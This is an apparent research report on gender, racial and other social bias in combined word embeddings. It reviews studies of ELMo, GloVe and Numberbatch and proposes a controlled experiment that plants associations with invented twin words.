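A contextual embedding gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so "bank" has one vector in a sentence about money and another in a sentence about a river. ELMo, from 2018, was an early example. Developers often fed its vectors into a system alongside ordinary word vectors, which made the input a kind of meta-embedding.

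Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, compared the resolver based on GloVe with a newer one that uses both GloVe and ELMo:

| F1 score | GloVe | GloVe and ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark (OntoNotes) | 67.7 | 72.7 |
| Meaning only, follows stereotype | 76.0 | 79.1 |
| Meaning only, defies stereotype | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| Gap | 26.6 | 29.6 |
| Grammar helps, follows stereotype | 88.7 | 93.0 |
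| Grammar helps, defies stereotype | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| Gap | 13.5 | 7.1 |

The gap grew by 3.0 points on the meaning-only sentences and shrank by 6.4 points on the others. In the first group, the newer resolver was no worse on sentences that contradict stereotypes, but nearly all of its improvement came on sentences that follow them. According to the paper's results table, the gap in this group is 29.6 points, about 11% larger than with GloVe, although the introduction describes it as nearly 30% higher.

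The two resolvers differ in several ways besides ELMo. *Higher-order Coreference Resolution with Coarse-to-fine Inference* (Lee, He and Zettlemoyer, 2018) describes the newer one, which considers phrases of up to 30 words instead of 10, has three layers of one network component instead of one, and uses different GloVe vectors. It also has a faster way to discard unlikely answers, and a second pass in which earlier decisions inform later ones. On the benchmark's test set, adding ELMo raised accuracy from 67.2 to 70.4, and the other changes raised it to 73.0. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from the other changes, and these results don't show how much of the change in bias came from ELMo.

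The comparison also included no resolver that used ELMo alone. It therefore shows what happened when developers added a source and made other changes, but not whether the combination was more biased than its average source or its most biased one.

In a cleaner comparison in the same paper, Zhao and colleagues changed the vectors without retraining the resolver. They ran ELMo on each test sentence and on a copy with the gendered words swapped, then averaged the two vectors for each word. If "developer" leans male in one version and female in the other, these leanings should largely cancel. The gap on meaning-only sentences fell from 29.6 points to 14.3 and 11.1 in the two variants they tried, and the gap on sentences with helpful grammar fell to 1.6 and 1.1. At least half of the larger gap therefore depended on information that averaging removed from the input vectors.

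Retraining the resolver on the original text plus a gender-swapped copy worked even better. The meaning-only gap fell to 1.0 points with GloVe and ELMo and to 1.1 with GloVe alone, so the newer resolver was no longer more biased. The text used to train a system for its task can therefore affect whether an additional embedding makes the system more biased.

ELMo's vectors contain gender information. In the text used to train ELMo, male pronouns are about three times as common as female ones. A nonlinear classifier given only the ELMo vector of an occupation word identified the person's gender correctly in 95.1% of cases for men and 80.6% for women. This information isn't in itself a stereotype, because a good contextual vector for "engineer" should reflect "her" in a sentence about an engineer who "went back to her home", and a pronoun resolver needs that information. The difference between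 the two accuracies is more worrying, although the test set had only 62 examples before the researchers added gender-swapped copies.

### Numberbatch and the recognition of names

Numberbatch shows much less bias than word2vec or GloVe on several tests of the vectors, including sentiment tests. But *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Mishra, He and Belli, 2020) found that Numberbatch did not treat groups more equally in that task.

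They trained the same type of neural network on a standard set of news articles three times, using the larger Common Crawl version of GloVe, Numberbatch 19.08 or ELMo. They then inserted 123 first names, typical of eight groups, into sentence templates. A template might produce "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash", for example. All the possible combinations came to 217 million sentences. These are the percentages of names that each system recognised as people:

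| Names typical of | GloVe | Numberbatch | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 89.3 | 70.4 | 89.4 |
| Black men | 90.2 | 84.1 | 89.9 |
| Hispanic women | 87.4 | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Hispanic men | 79.4 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| Muslim women | 90.7 | 85.4 | 81.3 |
| Muslim men | 93.5 | 77.9 | 92.7 |
| White women | 96.8 | 96.3 | 91.2 |
| White men | 97.0 | 96.4 | 90.7 |
| A word missing from the vocabulary | 75.7 | 46.6 | 93.2 |

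The difference between the best- and worst-recognised groups was 26 points with Numberbatch, 18 with GloVe and 11 with ELMo. Mishra and colleagues also inserted the names into 289 real news sentences, where the differences were 13, 12 and 7 points respectively.

The difference between Numberbatch and GloVe in recognising names depended on the group. Numberbatch nearly matched GloVe on names typical of white people and did better on the names of Hispanic men, but it did much worse on those of Black women and Muslim men. Some of the test names came from the collection that ConceptNet's developers had used in debiasing Numberbatch, which should have helped it if debiasing for sentiment also made names easier to recognise.

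Missing words partly explain the gap. Numberbatch has no vector for five of the 16 names typical of Black women (Lakisha, Latisha, Nichelle, Nishelle and Shereen) or for two of the 15 typical of Muslim men. If the system recognised the missing names as often as other missing words, 46.6% of the time, it must have recognised the other 11 Black women's names about 81% of the time. Missing names would then account for about 11 of the 26 points between Black women and white men, and the other 15 would come from names that Numberbatch contains.

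GloVe has vectors for four of those five missing names. Numberbatch uses a selected vocabulary, so it can lack a name that one of its sources contains. In this test, most of the missing names were those of Black women. ELMo avoids the problem because it builds vectors from the letters of a word. It recognised the unknown word about as often as the group of names it recognised best.

The training articles also contain the test's white male names 148 times but never its Black female names. This imbalance can't explain the whole pattern, since white female names occur only 17 times and all three systems recognised them more than 91% of the time. All three systems used the same articles, so the articles alone can't explain the difference between GloVe and Numberbatch.

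The study doesn't show that merging embeddings caused Numberbatch's larger gap, because the knowledge graph, the debiasing or the compression could also have made some names harder to recognise. But Numberbatch has low scores on association tests and a large gap in the task, so removing the link between a name and unpleasant words doesn't ensure that a system will recognise it as a name.

### How sense embeddings are combined

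To combine embeddings of word senses, *Together We Make Sense* multiplies each source vector by a learned matrix, which brings it into a common space, and averages the results:

m(s) = (1/n) Σ P_j x_j(s)

where x_j(s) is the vector for sense s in source j, P_j is that source's matrix and n is the number of sources. If a source lacks the sense, the average uses the others. Coverage varies a lot: two of the paper's main sources have vectors for all 206,949 senses in the WordNet dictionary, while another covers only the 146,312 noun senses.

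Training balances two goals. One is to keep the dot product of any two senses in the combined space close to their dot product in every source. If a pair's dot products are 0.2 in one source and 0.6 in another, the total squared error is smallest at the mean, 0.4. This goal therefore affects associations much like concatenation does, pulling them toward the average of the sources, and gives no reason to expect amplification. But the matrices can't match every pair exactly, and they can stretch the space, so individual associations could end up above or below the mean.

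The other goal is to make the vector for a sense similar to the contextual vectors that a language model such as BERT gives to words used in that sense. This brings in associations from outside the source embeddings. If most of the example sentences for the medical sense of "nurse" are about women, or if the language model associates nurses with women, training could move the combined vector toward that association even if none of the source embeddings had the bias.

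The paper reports accuracy on choosing the right sense of a word and on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The bias test it recommends before deployment would need carefully chosen senses. An association with "she" is part of the meaning of WordNet's childcare sense of "nurse" but would be a stereotype for the hospital sense, a difference that word-level tests can't detect.

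### How sentence embeddings are combined

A sentence embedding represents a whole sentence as one vector. Bollegala and O'Neill describe work by Poerner and colleagues (2020), who scaled the sentence vectors from several models to length 1, then concatenated or averaged them. As with words, a sentence's association score after concatenation is the mean of its scores in the source embeddings.

Poerner and colleagues got their best results on sentence similarity with generalised canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in which the vectors from all the models vary together. Because it keeps patterns that the models share and tends to drop those found in only one, it should preserve a stereotype common to all the models and weaken one found in a single model. As with rotating word embeddings before averaging them, a shared stereotype could make up a larger part of what remains,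 depending on what else the models have in common.

A later method by Takahashi and Bollegala (2022) learns matrices and attention weights for the sources without labelled data. The method sets the weights to fit which words and sentences occur together, so they could favour either a more biased or a less biased source.

Bollegala and O'Neill also compare meta-embedding to distillation, in which developers train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. A student with several teachers can learn to reproduce their combined vectors. If it reproduced a concatenation of unit-length vectors exactly, its association scores would be the mean of the teachers' scores. In practice, students make errors that could weaken or strengthen an association, so testing only the teachers isn't enough to measure the student's bias.

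## An experiment that would settle the question

No published study seems to have set the biases of several embeddings in advance and then combined them. The four source embeddings in the 2022 experiment differ in training method, training text and vector length as well as bias, so its results have several possible explanations. A small laboratory could tell these explanations apart by training its own source embeddings. The design and arithmetic below are this report's own, except where a paper is cited.

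*Bias Silhouette Analysis* (Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2021) shows why it would help to know in advance how biased the embeddings are. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth wanted to check how accurate bias tests are, but had no embeddings with a known amount of bias, so they used GloVe as the biased example and Numberbatch as the unbiased one. On their scale, where 0.5 means no difference between the two, WEAT scored about 0.60 for gender and ethnicity and 0.54 for religion. Another test rated Numberbatch as slightly more gender-biased than GloVe. Either the tests are weak or the two embeddings differ less than expected, and we can't tell which from these results. They suggest that future researchers train reference embeddings on deliberately biased and unbiased text.

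### Setting the bias in the training text

One way to change the bias of a text is to swap its gendered words. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) did this to each document with a probability of one half, exchanging "he" with "she", "king" with "queen" and so on. They also paired 2,500 male first names with 2,500 female ones of similar frequency, because leaving "Tom" next to "executive" would preserve the bias.

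Swapping a smaller share of documents gives intermediate levels. Suppose a job word occurs h times near male words and s times near female words. If a share p of the documents is swapped, the difference between the two counts becomes, on average,

(1 − 2p)(h − s)

Swapping 25% of documents therefore halves the difference, and swapping 50% removes it.

But equalizing the counts doesn't produce an unbiased embedding. After Hall Maudslay and colleagues treated Wikipedia this way, the effect size was still 1.05 for mathematics and arts (down from 1.64) and 1.37 for science and arts (down from 1.51). A classifier could still tell formerly male-biased words from formerly female-biased ones with 88.9% accuracy. Some of this may reflect subject matter, since "engineer" appears with "car" regardless of the engineer's gender. The effect sizes also don't show how much of the raw difference remains.

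Swapping the gendered words in some documents also changes how common "he" and "she" are. If 75% of the gendered words are male, swapping them in a quarter of the documents lowers the figure to about 62.5%. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) hypothesizes that such frequencies can heavily affect measured bias, and tests this by randomly dropping sentences that contain "he".

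Invented twin words would avoid both problems:

1. Choose 200 common words for people, such as "analyst" and "neighbour".
2. Replace each occurrence of "analyst" with one of two invented words, say "norvel" and "tasmic", by tossing a coin. Do the same for the other words, with a new pair of twins for each.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which twin is the male one.
4. Find the sentences that contain a twin and gendered words of only one gender. Make those words male in 80% of the sentences with a male twin and in 20% of the sentences with a female twin. If a sentence contains both kinds of twin, use 50%.

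The twins have the same meaning and about the same frequency, so any difference between the male and female twins must come from the planted association or chance. "He" and "she" stay about equally common in the altered sentences because the changes for one twin offset those for the other. A 65/35 split gives a moderate bias, a 50/50 split gives none, and swapping the twins reverses the direction of the bias. The twins need unrelated spellings because fastText would link "analyst1" and "analyst2" through their shared letters.

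Counting words in the finished text would confirm that the planting worked. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) describes a bias measure that is based on such counts and can be tested with an odds ratio. Near a male twin, male words should be four times as common as female ones at the 80% setting and about 1.9 times as common at 65%.

Twins only test directly planted associations. Real stereotypes also include indirect links, such as that between "nurse" and "receptionist", so the laboratory should also train sources on text in which it has swapped 0%, 25% or 50% of documents, and test them on real job words. Finally, it should repeat the combinations with the four public embeddings from 2022, which are closer to what developers use but provide only one version of each source. Du and colleagues point out in their reliability study that using a pretrained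 embedding holds the randomness of training constant but doesn't remove it.

### Which sources to combine

Sources that are too similar would make the test unrealistic, so the laboratory could train word2vec and GloVe on Wikipedia, and word2vec and fastText on news. Each of these four sources would have four settings: no planted bias, moderate bias, strong bias, and strong bias in the reverse direction. Twelve rounds, each with new coin tosses and random seeds, would require 192 embeddings. This workload is realistic, since Du and colleagues trained the same number for their study (two methods, three texts and 32 seeds). Two of their texts were collections of forum posts with about 140 and 160 million tokens.

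The raw difference is the mean association score of the male twins minus that of the female twins. If a strongly biased source has a raw difference of 0.20 and a moderately biased one 0.10, these are the most useful combinations:

| Combination | Raw differences in the four sources | Mean | Most biased source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One biased source | 0.20, 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
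| Two biased sources | 0.20, 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unequal biases | 0.20, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Equal biases | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Opposite biases | 0.20, 0.20, −0.20, −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Concatenating unit-length vectors must reproduce the mean in every row, so any other result would indicate a software error. The other methods need not reproduce the mean.

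Amplification is clearest to test when the sources are equally biased. The mean bias then equals the highest, so a method can't raise the score just by giving a biased source more weight. With unequal biases, a result of 0.18 could come from weighting alone. Combining one biased source with three unbiased ones shows how far they dilute its bias. When sources have opposite biases, the experimenters need to keep the plus and minus signs of the scores, which Kaneko and colleagues did not do, or cancellation would look like a reduction of a shared bias.

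### Controls

Combining four versions of one source, trained on the same text with different random seeds, would isolate the effect of training noise, because the versions contain the same planted bias and add no information from other texts. If the combination has a higher effect size but the same raw difference, averaging out that noise is enough to explain the rise. The rise will probably be small, since most words have fairly consistent scores across seeds. Combining four identical copies would be a further check, because neither concatenating nor averaging them should change any score.

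Randomly rotating each source before averaging would show how much the result depends on chance overlaps between unrelated spaces. Rotation changes only the cross terms, which are the dot products between vectors from different sources. In 300 dimensions, the cosine between two randomly rotated gender directions is typically about 0.06, which would shift the raw difference by about 6% in either direction if the sources were equally biased. A hundred rotations would show the range. If the unrotated average falls outside that range, the spaces were already related, which could explain why averaging and concatenation gave different WEAT scores in 2022.

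The experiment would run every method once on the original vectors and once on vectors scaled to length 1, to isolate the effect of vector length. It would also need to control for the number of dimensions. A concatenation of four sources has 1,200 dimensions, so a fair comparison would include single sources trained with 1,200 dimensions.

As a last control, the experimenters could make another 100 pairs of twins and plant a harmless association in the same way, using links to "summer" and "winter". If a combining method raises both the gender difference and the season difference by 20%, it strengthens whatever the sources share. If only the gender difference rises, the cause must be something about gender words or their vectors.

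The reseeded copies would add 36 embeddings (three extra copies in each round), the 1,200-dimensional sources would add 48, and the swapped documents would add 144. That would bring the total to 420, a little over twice as many as Du and colleagues trained.

### What to measure

The experiment needs four measures: the raw difference, the effect size, recoverability and the gap in a task. Before using a measure on meta-embeddings, the laboratory should check that the measure ranks the single sources in order of their planted bias, from none to moderate to strong.

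To measure recoverability, the experimenters would train a classifier on the twins of 100 of the original words and test it on the 200 twins of the other 100. Random guessing gives 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Using both a linear classifier and a small neural network would detect more kinds of information than using either alone. Since coin tosses decided which twins were male, accuracy clearly above 50% in a source with no planted bias would suggest a mistake in the experiment. For real words, the labels could come from the Glasgow Norms, which *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* also used. They include human ratings of gender association for around 5,500 words.

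Pronoun resolution is a suitable task because the twins are words for people. It makes sense to freeze the embeddings while training the resolvers, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did with their systems, because training could otherwise change the vectors and blur the differences between them. Every resolver should have the same design and training sentences, and the experimenters should train several with different seeds for each embedding. The sentences should be ordinary text without gender-swapped copies. In earlier work, adding such copies reduced the gap to about one point both with and without ELMo, which would leave little to compare.

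The test sentences would use both twins of each word, with "he" and with "she". The gap is the accuracy when the pronoun fits the twin's planted gender minus the accuracy when it doesn't. Both accuracies are measured on the same sentences, so differences in difficulty cancel. According to *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, one way of calculating confidence intervals would require more than 11,903 samples for WinoBias, far more than it contains. Fifteen templates, 400 twins and two pronouns give 12,000 sentences. Sentences about the same original word are not independent, so the analysis has to treat them as a group.

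A second task, such as hate speech detection, would show whether the result depends on pronouns.

### Random seeds and word lists

Bias scores depend more on the choice of words and scoring rule than on the random seed. Du and colleagues compared a cosine-based rule, RIPA, and the share of male-biased and female-biased words among a word's neighbours, and found that the three generally disagreed. The embedding method explained 43% of the variation in how well the rules agreed about a word, and the training text explained 3%. Rare words were less stable across seeds, with poor consistency for about 0.1% of the full vocabulary against 0.01% of the 10,000 most common words.

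In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 papers on bias. The "seeds" are the words in these lists, not random seeds. They compared several lists of female words by their similarity to unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results in an embedding trained on reviews of romance novels, but widely varying results in one trained on reviews of history books and biographies. A researcher asking which genre portrays women more negatively could reach different conclusions depending on the list. Some lists also build in the bias they are meant to measure, such as a list of words for domestic work that includes "mom".

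Small changes to the test words can also affect bias scores. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that scores depend heavily on which gendered pair researchers use and on whether a word is singular or plural. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* recalculated several measures on random halves of a list of occupations, and WEAT scores changed about ten times as much as the others.

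The usual significance test doesn't cover this uncertainty because, as Antoniak and Mimno point out, it doesn't account for words that someone else might have chosen. It also has little power with short lists. In an experiment on occupations in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, it found only two words significantly biased, while the odds ratio test found most of them biased.

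To deal with these problems, the experimenters would calculate each interval by randomly resampling the 12 rounds, the 200 original words (keeping twins together) and the male and female terms, then recalculating every score. They should also repeat the analysis with several published lists of gendered terms. For the GloVe sources, they will have the co-occurrence counts that GloVe-V needs, so they can also use that method and build a new meta-embedding from each sampled version. Vallebueno and colleagues note that resampling documents can miss the uncertainty GloVe-V estimates, for instance when a rare word appears in the same way across many documents.

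The experimenters should use paired comparisons, subtracting the baseline's score from the combination's within each round before averaging. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 0.020 across rounds, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9. Over 12 rounds, the standard error of the difference is 0.0026 with pairing and 0.0082 without.

If four sources are equally biased and each measured score has a random error of 0.01, the highest of the four scores will be about 0.01 too high on average, which makes amplification harder to detect. The laboratory can avoid this by using half of the rounds to identify the most biased source and the other half to measure its bias.

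The laboratory should also decide in advance what counts as "unchanged", because a non-significant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. A reasonable rule is that the whole 95% interval must lie within 5% of the baseline for raw differences and within one point for task gaps. Five combining methods, six combinations of sources and four measures make 120 comparisons, of which about six would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The laboratory should therefore name the main comparisons beforehand, ideally the raw difference and the task gap for four equally biased sources.

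### Race, religion and non-binary gender

Results for gender may not apply to other groups. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) had 247 people rate 57 identities, such as "nurse", "senator" and "thug", on 17 scales. They then compared the average ratings with 12 public embeddings. Among gender, age and race, only gender ratings matched the embeddings well. They also cite an earlier study with correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity.

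Much of the difference came from how widely the identities were spread along each scale. This spread had a correlation of 0.91 with how well embeddings matched the ratings. The list included words such as "father" and "sister", which lie at the extremes of the gender scale. Joseph and Morgan warn that a list of identities that are heavily racialised but not strongly gendered might reverse the result.

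If racial associations are weaker and noisier, the sources' scores for them will probably correlate less, so combining the sources could have a different effect. Suppose four sources each have an effect size of 0.5, with equal raw differences and spreads. If their scores correlate at 0.8, concatenation raises the effect size to 0.54. If they correlate at 0.3, it rises to 0.73, although the raw difference is the same. A study of racial bias could therefore report much more "amplification" than a study of gender bias, purely because concatenation averages out differences between the sources.

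Experimenters can use twins to test this explanation by planting ethnic and gender associations of equal strength. If combining the embeddings affects both kinds of association in the same way, differences found with real words probably come from how strong and consistent the associations are in ordinary text.

Names are the obvious way to plant ethnic associations, but they are harder to pair than "he" and "she". Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest extending their name swaps to race, which they believed no one had tried, but they expect that pairs could be difficult to find. Published name lists can be unreliable. Antoniak and Mimno found that a list of surnames for Black Americans and another for white Americans both contained "Harris" and "Robinson", and the embedding barely separated the two lists. First names clearly linked to one group would work better.

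The names should also vary in frequency. Vallebueno and colleagues measured how closely twentieth-century American texts associated Asian surnames with words for outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre". The most frequent surnames exaggerated the association, probably because many belonged to historical figures such as Mao.

Religious terms rarely form natural pairs, and Antoniak and Mimno found that pairing Christian and Islamic words differently can change the bias direction calculated from them. A safer design would use a few comparable labels, such as "Christian", "Muslim", "Hindu" and "Jewish", and compare the averages for each group. RNSB could then summarise all the groups at once.

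For non-binary gender, each original word could have three invented versions, one occurring mostly with "he", one with "she" and one with a newer pronoun such as "xe". Singular "they" is more common in real text, but a word embedding gives it the same vector as plural "they". The experiment would show how methods for combining embeddings treat a third group when it has enough data, but not how they treat non-binary people in ordinary text, where the newer pronouns are rare.

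The experiment should also include age. Joseph and Morgan found that Numberbatch, which scores low on several tests of gender and ethnic bias, was the only embedding that consistently correlated highly with people's ratings of age.

### Languages other than English

Translating the English tests isn't enough. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that in the existing Spanish version of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for both science and the arts were grammatically feminine, including "ciencia" (science) and "novela" (novel). Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the results were misleading. The researchers replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica". They also replaced names such as "Amy", which are uncommon in Spanish-speaking communities and suggest a higher social class there.

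Twins are harder to build in Spanish because articles and adjectives must agree with the noun. The experimenters could start with words that have one form for both genders, such as "periodista" (journalist), and change the article along with the other gendered words. Pronoun resolution wouldn't work as the task, because gender marking often reveals the answer. Hate speech detection could replace it, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' word lists for bias against migrants would extend the experiment beyond gender.

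A language such as Finnish, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she", would make a useful contrast. There the experimenters would have to plant gender associations through names and nouns, which are less frequent than pronouns.

### What each result would mean

Several rows of this table can apply to the same combining method:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The effect size rises, but the raw difference stays at the source mean and the task gap does not widen | Noise averaging: the bias is more consistent but not stronger |
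| The raw difference exceeds the source mean but not the most biased source | Amplification relative to the average source, possibly because a biased source has more weight |
| The raw difference exceeds the most biased source, and the season difference grows as much | The method strengthens whatever the sources share, including biases |
| The raw difference exceeds the most biased source, and the season difference does not grow | Amplification specific to the social association |
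| A rise disappears when all vectors have length 1 | Unequal vector lengths caused the rise |
| A rise under averaging comes and goes with random rotations | Chance overlap between the spaces caused the rise |
| The raw difference falls, but recoverability stays as high as in the most revealing source | The bias remains in a form that association scores miss |
| The task gap is wider than with any single source | Amplification that matters in use, whatever the vectors' own scores |
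| The raw difference, effect size and task gap all stay at the source mean | Carry-over without amplification |

Here is how the noise-averaging row might look for four equally biased sources combined by plain averaging. All the numbers are invented:

| | Source mean | Most biased source | Combination | Combination minus source mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.001 (−0.004 to 0.006) |
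| Effect size | 1.60 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 0.18 (0.13 to 0.23) |
| Recoverability | 91% | 92% | 97% | 6 points (4 to 8) |
| Task gap | 8.0 points | 8.6 points | 8.1 points | 0.1 points (−0.6 to 0.8) |

The interval for the raw difference lies within 5% of the source mean (0.010 either way), and the interval for the task gap lies within one point, so both count as unchanged. The effect size has clearly risen and exceeds that of even the most biased source. Recoverability has risen too, because less random variation makes the male and female twins easier to tell apart. If the combination of reseeded copies had an effect size of 1.62, training noise would explain only 0.02 of the rise in effect size, and the rest would come from averaging out differences between the texts and methods.

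If the task gap had instead been 10.6 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.8 points above the most biased source, the conclusion would be that the meta-embedding amplifies bias in a way that matters in use. The raw difference would be unchanged, but the resolver would make more stereotyped errors, perhaps because more consistent associations are easier for it to use.
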